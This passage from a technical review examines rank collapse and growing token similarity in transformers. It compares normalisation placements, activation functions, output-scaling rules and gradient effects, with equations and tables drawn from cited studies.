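Since ρ = p/q, the first equation for p can also be written as p_new = p(1 + s₀/q). While the tokens are dissimilar, their average is short and adds little to the stream. Then q stays near 1 and p grows by a factor of 1 + s₀ per layer, just as in Post-Norm. Once the tokens are alike, ρ is close to 1 and each layer adds about s₀ to q. The stream's squared length then grows linearly with the layer number l, the attention strength falls like 1/l, and

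1 − ρ ≈ D/(s₀l)

The following table compares the two placements for attention layers alone, starting from text with repeated words and embeddings whose entries have variance 1 (n = 2,048).

| Attention layers | t in Post-Norm | t in Pre-Norm |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 48 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 72 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 96 | 0.997 | 0.82 |

Wang and colleagues explain the slower growth in Pre-Norm by assuming, as Xiong and colleagues found, that the stream grows linearly with depth from the start. For that to happen while the tokens are still dissimilar, the feed-forward layers have to lengthen the stream. If they add a fixed amount c to q in every block, the attention strength in block l is s₀/(1 + cl), and multiplying the growth factors gives approximately

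(1 + cl)^(s₀/c)

This growth is polynomial, but the exponent can be large. The SwiGLU layers of Wang and colleagues have c ≈ 0.011, so the exponent is 10. Over 48 blocks, small similarities would grow about 72-fold, compared with 157-fold at constant strength.

### Small embeddings remove Pre-Norm's advantage

The values in the table are for embeddings as long as normalised tokens. If the embedding entries have a standard deviation of 0.02 instead, as in the GPT-style model of Chi and colleagues, the squared length is 2,500 times smaller. Pre-Norm still feeds normalised tokens into attention, so the attention output is as large as before, and the strength in the first layer rises from 1/9 to 278.

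For text with repeated words, the one-step formula predicts that the first attention layer raises t from 0.014 to about 0.70, the next SwiGLU layer lowers it to about 0.53, and the second attention layer raises it to about 0.91. These figures are rough, because the formula assumes that every pair of token vectors has the same cosine, but they show that Pre-Norm protects against collapse only when the embeddings are large enough compared with the outputs of the first layers. Wang and colleagues' version of Post-Norm normalises the embeddings before the first layer, so their initial size has no effect.

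### Clustering speed under six schemes

*Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of normalising an attention-only encoder. It treats depth as continuous time and follows only the directions of the tokens. These directions follow the same equation of motion under every scheme, except for a factor that sets each token's speed. The factor is 1 in Post-Norm and 1 divided by the length of the token's vector in Pre-Norm, so Pre-Norm tokens turn more slowly as they grow.

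To get exact rates, they set the query, key and value matrices to the identity and start from perpendicular tokens. Integrating their speeds gives the late behaviour of 1 − ρ:

| Scheme | What it does | Gap 1 − ρ at large depth l |
|---|---|---|
| Post-Norm | normalises after the addition | e^(−2l) |
| Square-root scaling | Post-Norm, with layer l's output divided by about √l | e^(−4√l) |
| nGPT, constant step α | normalises both the attention output and the sum | e^(−2αl) |
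| Pre-Norm | normalises the input of the layer | 1/l² |
| Mix-LN | Post-Norm in early layers, Pre-Norm in later ones | 1/l² |
| Peri-LN | normalises the input and output of the layer | 1/l² |

(The paper's text counts nGPT with a constant step among the polynomially slow schemes, but its formula gives exponential convergence.)

The Pre-Norm gap shrinks as 1/l² here, with identity value matrices, and as 1/l with random weights. In both cases, it shrinks because the shared part of each token grows with depth while the differences between tokens stay about the same size. With identity value matrices, each layer adds nearly the same vector, so the length of the shared part is proportional to l and its squared length to l². Independent random value matrices send each layer's contribution in a new direction, so the squared lengths of the contributions add, and the squared length of the shared part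 is proportional to l.

The schemes also differ in the first layers. The average of n perpendicular tokens has 1/√n of their length, and Peri-LN and nGPT rescale it to full length. For 2,048 tokens and equally long embeddings, this makes the tokens initially move about 45 times faster than in Post-Norm.

Karagodin and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because layers that hardly move the tokens are wasted. They recommend Peri-LN because it moves tokens quickly in early layers and slowly in later ones. In an untrained network, however, each token moves towards the others. If the tokens in a causal model start perpendicular with squared length d, and each has a normalised prefix average of the same length added to it, the average cosine rises from 0 to 1/3 in one layer, whereas Pre-Norm with s₀ = 1/9 would leave it close to 0.

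In a simulation with random weights, one head and d = 512, the normalisation schemes followed the order predicted by the theory. Similarity rose fastest at first in Peri-LN and nGPT, but Post-Norm and nGPT eventually collapsed faster than Pre-Norm and Peri-LN.

### How far RMSNorm itself can move similarity

The one-step formula can be applied repeatedly only if normalisation leaves t unchanged, which is exactly true when the tokens already have equal lengths. In Post-Norm, tokens have equal lengths on average after a feed-forward layer, because the layer adds the same expected squared length at every position. After causal attention, early tokens are slightly longer because they average over fewer tokens.

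Wang and colleagues bound the resulting change. RMSNorm multiplies each row of the token matrix by its own positive factor. Let μ be the mean of these factors, and let η be the largest deviation of any factor from μ, divided by μ. If η is below 1, then

(√t − η)²/(1 + η)² ≤ t_new ≤ (√t + η)²/(1 − η)²

where the lower bound becomes 0 if η exceeds √t. To prove this, split each factor into μ and a deviation. Multiplying every row by μ leaves t unchanged. The deviations can change the norm of the whole matrix, and also the norm of its mean-row part, by at most ημ‖X‖.

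For s = 1/9 and t = 0.5, the first token's squared length after attention is about 5% greater than that of late tokens, which gives η ≈ 0.025. The bound allows any new similarity from 0.44 to 0.56, although the attention layer raised t by only 0.026. The bound is loose because it allows every row to deviate as much as the first. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens, only a few early rows deviate noticeably, and the actual change is on the order of 0.0001.

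Normalisation can matter much more when there is no skip connection. After one layer of pure prefix averaging over perpendicular tokens, early tokens are much longer than later ones. RMSNorm makes all lengths equal, which raises t from 0.24 to 0.67 without changing the angle between any two tokens. In this example, η is about 0.97 and the bound is useless.

### Does LayerNorm prevent collapse?

Dong and colleagues argued that LayerNorm plays no role in rank collapse. They treated its rescaling as a matrix that multiplies the tokens from the right, where it could be absorbed into the value matrix. Wu and colleagues point out that this is the wrong side. LayerNorm rescales each token separately, so its matrix multiplies from the left and cannot merge with a matrix that acts on the entries of every token alike. (Like most theorists, they leave out the subtraction of the mean, which makes LayerNorm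 the same as RMSNorm up to a constant.)

The corrected argument leaves open whether tokens collapse. For attention without skip connections, Wu and colleagues prove that they collapse under some conditions and not under others. If every value matrix is orthogonal, and so preserves lengths and angles, tokens still converge exponentially to one vector. For a causal mask, the proof also requires that no two input tokens have negative cosine similarity. Wu and colleagues found that the embeddings of BERT and ALBERT meet this condition.

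The opposite result uses specially chosen weights. In the smallest example, two tokens have two entries each and a causal mask. The query and key matrices are zero, so attention is exactly C_2, and every layer uses the same value matrix, which turns (a, b) into (a, b + wa) for some w > 1. Suppose the first token has settled at (0, 1). Before normalisation, the second token becomes half of

(a, b + wa + 1)

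The 1 comes from the first token, and wa comes from the value matrix. If a = −1/w, the value matrix pushes the second token away from the first exactly as hard as attention pulls it closer. The two terms cancel, and normalisation returns the second token to (a, b). With w = 2, for example, it can stay at (−0.5, −0.87) through any number of layers. Without normalisation, both tokens collapse once the value matrices are scaled to remain bounded.

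Wu and colleagues extend this construction to N tokens. With one suitable value matrix, the same network has stationary states of every rank from 1 to full, and inputs in a set of positive probability never converge to rank 1. This refutes the claim that LayerNorm can never affect rank collapse.

The construction does not resemble random initialisation, because it reuses one carefully chosen value matrix in every layer. An untrained network draws a new value matrix for each layer, so the push away from other tokens has no consistent direction. The construction also sets the query and key weights to zero, but this matters little because attention in an untrained network is close to uniform. A wide random value matrix roughly preserves the angle between a given pair of tokens, so the theorem on orthogonal matrices is the better guide.

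These stationary states can also have high rank and high similarity at once. The construction needs w ≥ N for all ranks to coexist, and every token in the full-rank states then has an entry of ±√(1 − 1/w²) in the same coordinate. With 128 tokens and w = 128, this entry is ±0.99997, so all the tokens lie almost on one line.

One experiment seems to favour LayerNorm more strongly. Wu and colleagues built a randomly initialised BERT with 128 layers and measured how far the token representations were from their mean row. This distance fell exponentially with depth when the model had only attention, but showed no downward trend after they added LayerNorm.

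Part of this contrast comes from token vectors shrinking. BERT's initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, so without normalisation each layer shortens even identical tokens to about a third of their length, and the distance falls whether or not the tokens become more alike. Shrinking does not explain why the distance stayed high with LayerNorm, which keeps the lengths fixed. Nearly uniform attention should give all tokens almost the same vector within a few layers, and rescaling cannot separate them again. Dropout, if left on, would be enough to keep the tokens distinct. Repeating the test without dropout and reporting t would show whether the theory is incomplete.

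### Why SwiGLU layers reduce similarity slightly

A feed-forward layer processes each token separately, but it can still change the angle between two tokens. SwiGLU passes one of its two projections through SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) before multiplying them. For two tokens with cosine ρ, the expected product of their entries is therefore proportional to ρ·m(ρ), where the factor ρ comes from the plain projection and

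m(ρ) = E[SiLU(u) SiLU(v)]

Here u and v are Gaussians with correlation ρ and, under the standard initialisation, variance 1/3. Wang and colleagues compute m(0) ≈ 0.006 and m(1) ≈ 0.100, and m is nearly linear in between. The outputs for the two tokens have a cosine of about ρ·m(ρ)/m(1), which is always below ρ. For example, it is 0.27 when ρ = 0.5.

The skip connection adds these less similar outputs to the tokens, and the resulting change in similarity is

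Δt = −ξ(t − 1/n)(m(1) − m(ρ)) / (1 + ξm(1))

where ξ = 1/9 combines the variances of the other two weight matrices. Wang and colleagues bound the size of this change by ξm(1), or about 0.011 per layer. With their values for m, the largest change is in fact only about 0.0026, at t = 0.5. That cancels a tenth of the increase of 0.026 from attention.

The effect is easier to see over 48 blocks. For text with repeated words, SwiGLU layers lower the predicted final similarity from 0.70 to 0.59 in Post-Norm and from 0.49 to about 0.29 in Pre-Norm. The drop is larger in Pre-Norm because the feed-forward layers also increase the norm of the residual stream, which weakens the effect of attention in every later block.

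### Why GELU layers make different sequences alike

*Transformers Are Born Biased* describes feed-forward layers that have the opposite effect. It studies GPT-2-style models, whose feed-forward layers apply GELU to a single projection, and compares the last tokens of different random sequences. It attributes the growing similarity between sequences to GELU. It attributes the similarity within a sequence to attention, which then increases the similarity between sequences further.

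GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so its average output is positive even when its input averages zero. Every token's hidden entries therefore have the same positive mean. The feed-forward layer's second weight matrix turns this mean into a vector whose direction depends only on the random weights, and the skip connection adds the same vector to every token of every sequence.

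SiLU has a positive mean too, but SwiGLU multiplies SiLU's output by the plain projection. That projection is positive as often as negative, so the product averages zero and adds no fixed vector. The next table shows how each type of layer changes the cosine between two tokens before adding the skip connection. The GELU column assumes weights of standard deviation 0.02 and d = 768. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

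| Cosine of the inputs | SwiGLU output | GELU output | ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The first row matters most for unrelated sequences, whose tokens start out perpendicular. SwiGLU keeps them perpendicular, while GELU gives them a common vector that accounts for 11% of the output's squared length. Attention then averages over the prefix, which cancels much of what is specific to each token but preserves the common vector.

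Attention alone would not make unrelated sequences alike, because it never mixes tokens from different sequences and its random value matrix has no preferred direction.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* fed thousands of random sequences into untrained models and recorded which token each model ranked as most likely to come next. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so without bias, even the most frequent top-ranked token would rank first in only about 0.05% of 10,000 sequences.

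| Untrained model | Layers | d | Share of sequences with the same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | 12 | 768 | 2.60–6.75% |
| GPT-2 with 1.2 billion parameters | 24 | 2,048 | 3.95–10.20% |
| Small LLaMA-2 | 12 | 768 | 0.06–0.09% |

The ranges cover two random seeds and sequences of 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens. In the GPT-2 models, the bias grew with sequence length, as expected from averaging over longer prefixes. With one seed, the small model's most common top token ranked first in 3.00% of 64-token sequences and 6.75% of 1,024-token sequences. Changing the seed changed which token was most common, as expected if the common vector comes from the weights.

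LLaMA-2, which uses SwiGLU, had a bias barely above chance. The two architectures also differ in other ways, such as the type of normalisation, so this comparison alone does not prove that the activation function is responsible. It does show that prefix averaging does not necessarily produce similarity between sequences.

### Networks that replace normalisation with a bounded function

Some recent transformers replace LayerNorm with a function applied to each entry h before every sublayer, such as tanh(αh) in Dynamic Tanh or erf(αh) in Derf, where α is trainable. Alekseev studies these variants in encoders with ReLU feed-forward layers, assuming uniform attention.

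With Pre-Norm, the average cosine tends to 1 in this theory, because both attention and ReLU make tokens more alike. With the bounded functions it settles at a value below 1. The entries of the residual stream grow with depth, so in late layers tanh or erf returns little more than their signs. Two tokens with cosine c then enter the next sublayer with cosine

(2/π) arcsin c

which is smaller than c for any c between 0 and 1. For nearly identical tokens the drop is large, from 0.99 to 0.91 for example. Complete collapse is therefore unstable in these networks, since any small difference between tokens grows.

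Attention and ReLU still make the tokens more similar, and the final cosine depends on the balance between this and the function's opposing effect. Alekseev's equation gives a limit of about 0.66 for the default weights of the vision transformer in his experiments. A small α delays the opposing effect, because the function is almost linear until the entries become large. The drawback of keeping tokens distinct is that gradients grow faster towards the early layers than in Pre-Norm.

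### Shrinking each layer's output as depth increases

Noci and colleagues proposed multiplying the output of each sublayer by 1/√L before adding it to the skip connection, where L is the depth. This divides the attention strength by L. In a long sequence, each layer multiplies t/(1 − t) by about 1 + s, so after L layers the total factor is

(1 + s/L)^L < e^s

The limit does not depend on L. If the tokens start out distinct, they stay distinct however deep the network is.

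When the strength s_l varies between layers, the total factor is the product of all the terms 1 + s_l, which stays finite exactly when the sum s_1 + s_2 + … does. Herasimchyk and colleagues found a similar rule for mixing weights, but with random value matrices, the squared sizes of the layers' outputs must have a finite sum instead.

Dividing the output of layer l by √l, which uses the layer's number instead of the total depth, narrowly fails to meet this condition. With s = 1 before scaling, the factors are 1 + 1/l, and their product over L layers is exactly L + 1. Similarity therefore still tends to 1, but only polynomially. The table compares the two rules for Post-Norm attention layers on text with repeated words, with s = 1, which corresponds to weights of variance 1/d.

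| Depth L | t without scaling | t with outputs divided by √l | t with outputs divided by √L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.039 |
| 192 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.039 |
| 768 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.039 |

Pre-Norm is also in this borderline class. Once the stream grows linearly, its attention strength falls like 1/l without any explicit scaling.

The same rule applies to the model in *Homogenized Transformers*, where random updates accumulate in proportion to η²L/H, with step size η, depth L and H attention heads. If H is fixed, η must therefore shrink like 1/√L to keep the total finite as depth grows.

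When the weights are already small, strong scaling weakens attention too much. With s = 1/9 and outputs divided by √L, all the attention layers together raise t/(1 − t) by only about 12%, roughly as much as one unscaled layer, so the network starts close to one in which attention has no effect. For 48 layers, much milder scaling is enough. Multiplying each attention output by 0.6 lowers s to 0.04 and the final similarity from 0.70 to about 0.09. The stronger skip connections of Giorlandino and Goldt also reduce s. In Post-Norm, a skip strength of 1.5 divides it by 2.25.

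The 1/√L rule also requires independent value matrices. If they all point the layers' outputs in the same direction, as the identity matrices of Karagodin and colleagues do, the lengths of the outputs add instead of their squares. L outputs of relative size 1/√L then have a combined size of √L, which grows with depth, so preventing collapse would require dividing each output by L.

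## What collapse at initialisation does to gradients and training

Training changes where tokens attend by adjusting the attention logits. If all the values a token can attend to are the same vector, every set of attention weights gives the same average, so adjusting the logits cannot lower the loss. High similarity between tokens therefore shrinks the gradients of the query and key weights first.

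### Why identical tokens give queries and keys no gradient

Let o_i = Σ_j P_ij v_j be the attention output for token i. Differentiating the softmax shows that small changes δa_ij in the logits change this output by

δo_i = Σ_j P_ij δa_ij (v_j − o_i)

If every v_j is the same vector, o_i is that vector too, and every term is zero. The query and key matrices affect the layer's output only through the logits, so their gradients are exactly zero.

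Noci and colleagues proved this for attention without a mask. They assume that attention is exactly uniform, with every entry of P equal to 1/n, and that the layer's input is n copies of one vector. The expected squared norm of the loss gradient is then zero with respect to both W_Q and W_K. The derivation above gives the same result for any attention weights and any mask.

Uniform attention matters more when tokens are similar but not identical, because it leads to a formula for the size of the gradient. Write S for the attention output PXW_V, m for the mean row of X, and σ_V² and σ_K² for the variances of the value and key weights. Then

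E‖∂S/∂W_Q‖² = (σ_V² σ_K² d/n²) · E[‖X‖² · ‖XᵀX − n mᵀm‖²]

The matrix XᵀX − n mᵀm describes how the tokens vary around their mean. The differences between tokens enter it twice because both the values and the keys have to differ. If these differences stay spread over the same directions as the token similarity t rises, the gradient norm shrinks in proportion to 1 − t. At t = 0.99, it is about 1% of its value for perpendicular tokens. Rotary encodings already make the keys differ by position, so only the differences between values matter, and the gradient norm shrinks in proportion to √(1 − t), to about 10% at the same similarity.

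Noci and colleagues justify assuming uniform attention by letting d_k go to infinity. In their set-up, the logit variance is ‖x‖⁴/d_k², which vanishes only if the tokens keep a fixed length as d_k grows. If the tokens have squared length d = d_k, the variance is 1. Their simulations with dimensions of about 512 still stayed close to the formulas.

The expected squared gradient of the value weights, by contrast, is proportional to the squared length of the mean row, so it grows with t. In an untrained Post-Norm network, Noci and colleagues found that query and key gradients fell with depth while value gradients rose. They suggest that such imbalances explain why people train transformers with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. These optimisers rescale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which can compensate for small gradients but not for gradients that are exactly zero.

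The formulas for attention and SwiGLU give a rough estimate of 0.59 for token similarity after the last block of Wang and colleagues' 48-layer Post-Norm model. The query and key gradients there should therefore be about 40% of their value for perpendicular tokens, which would slow learning but not stop it. Earlier layers, where tokens are still distinct, lose less of their gradient and could separate the tokens again within a few training steps. Noci and colleagues also raise this possibility, but when they trained Post-Norm translation models of increasing depth, escaping collapse was harder in the deeper ones.

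### How Post-Norm weakens the gradient on its way back

Wang and colleagues study a different effect, which weakens the whole gradient as it travels from the loss back to the early layers. When a gradient passes backwards through RMSNorm, it loses its component along the input row y and shrinks by the factor

√d/‖y‖

The longer the input vector y to layer normalisation is, the smaller the gradient passed back through it. In Post-Norm, y is the sum of the skip connection and the sublayer's output, so this scaling applies to the entire gradient. In Pre-Norm, it applies only to the part that passes through the sublayer, and the skip connection carries the rest back unchanged.

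The sublayer can also enlarge the gradient. Let b be the norm of the gradient at the sublayer's input divided by its norm just after the skip connection's addition. If all tokens are identical, one sublayer and its normalisation multiply the norm of the gradient by at most

c = b√d/‖y‖

The gradient shrinks whenever ‖y‖²/d exceeds b². If c stays below some constant smaller than 1 in every sublayer, the gradient shrinks geometrically towards the early layers. With c = 0.8, for example, the 96 sublayers of a 48-layer model would reduce it to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size.

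Since b comes from the gradients themselves, this theorem mainly separates two influences on how much the gradient shrinks, namely how long y becomes and how far b compensates.

At initialisation the gradient shrinks only modestly. Attention increases a normalised token's squared length from d to about d(1 + sρ). If the gradient points in unrelated directions at different positions, it mostly cancels when it passes back through the attention averages, so b is close to 1. Each attention layer then multiplies the gradient by about 1/√(1 + sρ). With s = 1/9, this factor is 1 for perpendicular tokens and 0.95 for identical ones. Even if the tokens were identical throughout, 48 attention layers would reduce the gradient only about 12-fold.

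Training can make y longer. RMSNorm ignores the length of y, so the gradient is always perpendicular to it. In a collapsed layer, a gradient step on the output projection adds the same perpendicular vector to every row. If the step changes the whole matrix Y by −ηU, Pythagoras gives

‖Y_new‖² = ‖Y‖² + η²‖U‖²

The same holds for the last matrix of the feed-forward layer. Each such step can only lengthen the rows, which weakens the gradient further. The proof covers plain gradient steps on one matrix at a time. Wang and colleagues instead trained with AdamW and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, so measurements are needed to establish whether the growth occurs in practice.

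### The best loss a collapsed network can reach

If the last layer outputs the same vector for every token, the network predicts the same probabilities at every position. Suppose the correct next tokens in a sequence are "the", "the", "cat" and "sat". The best prediction is 1/2 for "the" and 1/4 for each of the other two, which gives an average loss of 1.04 nats. In general, the best prediction assigns each token its frequency among the targets, and the lowest possible loss is the entropy of those frequencies. Wang and colleagues call this minimum the *frequency loss*.

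At this optimum, the errors at different positions sum to zero. Every position in a collapsed layer has the same input, so the gradient of a weight matrix depends only on that sum and is also zero. The value and feed-forward weights then stop changing, along with the query and key weights.

A causal mask makes exact collapse even more restrictive. The first token never receives information from later ones, so if every final vector equals the first token's, all predictions depend on the first token alone. The network then cannot adapt to the text's word frequencies. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the loss after collapse matched frequencies pooled over many sequences better than frequencies computed separately for each sequence.

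Near-collapse is much less restrictive. For normalised final tokens, the lower bound of Wang and colleagues becomes

loss ≥ frequency loss − 2‖W_lm‖√(d(1 − t))

where ‖W_lm‖ is the largest singular value of the matrix that turns final tokens into output scores. With d = 512 and ‖W_lm‖ = 4, the bound comes within 0.1 nats of the frequency loss only when 1 − t is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷. At t = 0.99 it rules out nothing, because the output matrix could amplify the small remaining differences into useful predictions.

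### The same model at two learning rates

Wang and colleagues trained their 48-layer Post-Norm model on C4, a dataset of web text, with 2,000 warmup steps during which the learning rate rises to its maximum. The outcome depended on that maximum:

| Maximum learning rate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 6 × 10⁻⁴ | stable for all 40,000 steps |
| 8 × 10⁻⁴ | collapse near step 2,644 |
| 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 × 10⁻³ | collapse, then a loss close to the frequency loss |

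High similarity at initialisation therefore does not by itself determine whether a run collapses. The first two runs used the same architecture and the same distribution of initial weights, yet only one collapsed. The run at 8 × 10⁻⁴ collapsed more than 600 steps after warmup ended, when the similarity of the last layer and the loss rose sharply together. The tokens must have been more distinct before then, so the network had not simply stayed collapsed from initialisation.

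The measurements around step 2,644 support the account of weakening gradients. In layers with high similarity, the RMSNorm factor √d/‖y‖ fell abruptly. The sublayers' compensation b rose but stayed below 2.5, and c dropped below 1 in most of the measured layers, though not in the first attention layer. Between steps 2,640 and 2,650, the gradients in early layers fell by orders of magnitude, while those in late layers changed much less.

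All of this happened during the transition, so it better explains why the network stayed collapsed than why it collapsed. Wang and colleagues say they cannot explain what causes the sudden rise at a particular step.

Earlier research disagrees about the underlying cause. Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2022), in *B2T Connection*, identify the normalisation in Post-Norm as the main source of vanishing gradients and unstable training. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) argues that the output of a Post-Norm layer depends heavily on its sublayer, so the network amplifies the effect of each weight update, and that unbalanced gradients are not the root cause. This amplification would fit the role of the learning rate in the newer runs. Larger updates might trigger the collapse and weak gradients might then prevent recovery, though nobody has yet shown that this sequence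 occurs.

Without warmup, the model failed even on a very small task. When Wang and colleagues trained it on a single sequence of 2,048 tokens, the loss approached the frequency loss of that sequence. A network of 180 million parameters should be able to memorise a text this short, so the failure must come from the optimisation.

### Attempts to reverse a collapse

In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) tested whether an extra term in the loss can repair a network that has already collapsed. They trained small Pre-Norm decoders with 12 or 24 blocks, width 128 and about 10 million parameters on educational web text. They caused the collapse by lowering a multiplier on the skip connection from 1 to 0.02 between steps 1,500 and 3,000. They then saved each collapsed network and trained copies of it for 4,000 more steps under different treatments.

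Three added loss terms rewarded more varied tokens. The gradient of the *penalty* shrinks as the network approaches collapse, while the *hinge*'s gradient with respect to the tokens stays constant in size. The third term was the mean squared cosine between pairs of tokens. A network counted as recovered when the stable rank of its last block, computed after subtracting the mean row, reached half its healthy value.

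| Treatment | Recovered, main study | Recovered, replication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Penalty, hinge or cosine loss, skip scale 0.02 | 0 of 8 each | 0 of 10 each |
| Skip scale raised gradually to 1 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Skip scale set to 0.1 at once | 2 of 8 | 5 of 10 |
| Skip scale set to 0.3 at once | 7 of 8 | 9 of 10 |
| Skip scale set to 0.6 at once | 8 of 8 | – |
| Skip scale set to 0.3 after 500 more steps | 2 of 8 | 3 of 10 |
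| Skip scale set to 0.3 after 1,500 more steps | 3 of 8 | 2 of 10 |
| Skip scale set to 0.3 after 3,000 more steps | 1 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The hinge failed even though its gradient was about 9% as large as the ordinary training loss's, and quadrupling its weight did not help. Its gradient reached the first blocks, where tokens still differed, but hardly reached the last ones. The hinge made tokens more varied in the early blocks, but the later blocks removed this variety.

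The query and key weights received almost no gradient from the ordinary loss. The gradient norm was below 10⁻⁶ in every block of 17 of the 18 collapsed networks, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 per block in healthy ones. Noci and colleagues derived this effect, and here it appears in networks that had already trained for thousands of steps. The small gradient is better evidence of similar tokens than the stable rank, because a stable rank near 1 with the mean row removed shows that the remaining differences lie along one direction, but not that they are small. The loss also suggests that the tokens are similar. It was 7.55 to 7.63 nats, close to the 7.64 nats of a model that uses only token frequencies.

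Setting the skip scale to 1 raised the query and key gradients at initialisation by a factor of at least about 10⁷. Hofmann and Mäder conclude that recovery depends on whether gradients reach the weights that have to change, rather than on the size of the added loss. However, the stronger skip connection also keeps tokens distinct in the forward pass, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a better forward pass from that of a better backward pass. The added losses also had to work while the cause of the collapse was still present.

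The networks collapsed at a skip-connection scale of 0.02 to 0.03, but when the scale rose gradually, they recovered only between 0.25 and 1. Waiting to strengthen the skip connection made recovery less likely, and no 24-block network recovered after a delay. All 42 networks whose stable rank recovered after their skip connection was strengthened still ended with a loss 0.21 to 0.56 nats above that of a healthy network at the same step, though part of the gap may reflect lost training time.

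Hofmann and Mäder also collapsed the stable rank of eight healthy 24-block networks by multiplying the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps, leaving the skip connection intact. The query and key gradients stayed above 10⁻⁴, and all eight networks recovered without intervention. At 32 times the usual rate, none recovered within 4,000 steps, although their stable rank was rising. These were Pre-Norm models, so the result does not show that Post-Norm models could recover from a collapse like the one at step 2,644.

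### When the weight matrices collapse instead

Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, describe a collapse that arises during training in the query and key matrices rather than in the tokens. Their theory covers a one-layer transformer with very small initial weights, trained on a two-class task.

The small weights make attention almost uniform at first. The output then depends on the mean token, the value matrix and the feed-forward weights, so these weights learn while the queries and keys hardly change. Once the other weights have nearly settled, the query and key matrices follow

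dW_Q/dt = F W_K and dW_K/dt = Fᵀ W_Q

for a fixed matrix F. They grow fastest along the direction of F's largest singular value. If that value is unique, W_Q and W_K both approach rank one after division by their norms.

When the query and key matrices have rank one, the logit between tokens i and j is proportional to (x_i · u)(x_j · w) for two fixed vectors u and w, so attention can still favour some tokens over others. Low rank in these matrices does not make tokens identical, and may simply mean that the layer has learned one rule for selecting tokens.

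The theory is connected to token collapse because F contains the covariance of the tokens within each sequence, much like the gradient formula of Noci and colleagues. If all tokens in every sequence are identical, F is zero and the second stage never begins.

Chen and Luo observed both stages in a one-layer model on synthetic data and in a two-layer model on WikiText. The two-layer model had skip connections but no normalisation. Neither experiment tests how similarity builds up across dozens of layers.

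### Do skip connections already rule out rank collapse?

*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* argues that rank collapse does not occur in models such as BERT, because skip connections generically prevent it. Its central theorem considers an attention layer with a skip connection and fixed weights. For almost every input X whose rank is below the maximum, the theorem states that

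rank(X + Attn(X)) > rank(X)

Adding a random matrix to a low-rank matrix almost always raises the rank, because low rank requires exact relations between the entries, and a random change breaks them.

As stated, though, the theorem has little content. "Almost every" refers to volume in the space of all n-by-d matrices, where matrices below full rank have zero volume, so any claim about them would hold for "almost every" one. A repaired version could compare matrices of the same rank, and the paper's examples suggest that it would hold. Exactly identical tokens would still be an exception, because no later layer can separate them.

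Skip connections can keep the rank at its maximum in every layer while the similarity between tokens, t, rises towards 1, as it did in Yu and Zhang's untrained 100-layer BERT. The query and key gradients depend on the size of the differences between tokens, so they can shrink even at full rank.

The objection is still right that a network with a similarity of 0.99 has not lost all information about its tokens, though it is harder to train than one with distinct tokens. Full rank means that the tokens differ in as many directions as their number and dimension allow, so later layers or the output matrix could in principle amplify those differences. BERT's base version also has only 12 layers, too few for similarity to grow much when attention strength is small.

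### Can a stronger skip connection rescue Post-Norm?

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, propose a Post-Norm architecture called KEEL, which computes

X_new = Norm(L·X + F(Norm(X)))

Here L is the number of sublayers, so a model with 48 blocks has L = 96. Only the first block leaves the skip connection unscaled.

They derive the factor L from the gradient along the skip connections. In ordinary Post-Norm, they assume that the sublayer's output is as long as its input. The sum then has twice the squared length, and normalisation multiplies the gradient by 1/√2 in each sublayer, or by 2^(−L/2) in total. For 96 sublayers this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. With the weaker initial weights of Wang and colleagues, the loss of gradient at initialisation is far smaller, as the 12-fold estimate above shows. In KEEL the total factor is

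(1 + 1/L²)^(−L/2)

which is 0.995 for 96 sublayers and approaches 1 as depth increases.

The same scaling nearly stops the growth of similarity at initialisation. It divides the attention strength s by L², so with s = 1/9 the scaled attention layers of a 48-block model would together raise t/(1 − t) by less than 0.1%. But it also leaves most sublayers with almost no effect initially. In a comparison at 256 sublayers, KEEL had a higher loss than Pre-Norm early in training and a lower loss later, as one would expect from such a start.

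To test stability, Chen and Wei raised the learning rate steadily towards 0.05 over 5,000 steps and recorded the last value before training failed:

| Architecture | 64 sublayers | 512 sublayers |
|---|---|---|
| Post-Norm | 0.00030 | 0.00028 |
| Mix-LN | 0.00086 | 0.00035 |
| Pre-Norm | 0.00765 | 0.00467 |
| KEEL | 0.0101 | 0.00631 |

KEEL tolerated learning rates 34 and 23 times as high as ordinary Post-Norm did. But the absolute limits depend on the test. The learning rate rose by 0.00001 per step, so ordinary Post-Norm failed after about 30 steps. With a much slower warmup, the 96-sublayer model of Wang and colleagues trained stably at 0.0006, twice the limit in the table, though their set-up also differed in other ways.

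KEEL also trained successfully in full-length runs. At 512 sublayers, with the same peak learning rate for both models, KEEL averaged 58.1 over 14 benchmarks after 250 billion tokens, and Pre-Norm averaged 54.3. At 1,024 sublayers, or 512 blocks, the scores were 60.9 and 57.9, although Pre-Norm needed a lower learning rate to remain stable. In these experiments, KEEL removed the practical barrier to training very deep Post-Norm models. The evidence consists of learning rates, losses and benchmark scores, which is not enough to determine how much of the improvement comes from keeping tokens distinct.

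One of Chen and Wei's failed designs suggests that initialisation is only part of the explanation. They first scaled the skip connection by L without normalising the sublayer's input again, which was less stable than Pre-Norm and ended up performing worse. The extra normalisation does almost nothing in an untrained network, because its input is already normalised and the learned gains all equal 1. The designs with and without it start with nearly the same token similarity and the same gradients along the skip connections, and diverge only once training changes the weights.
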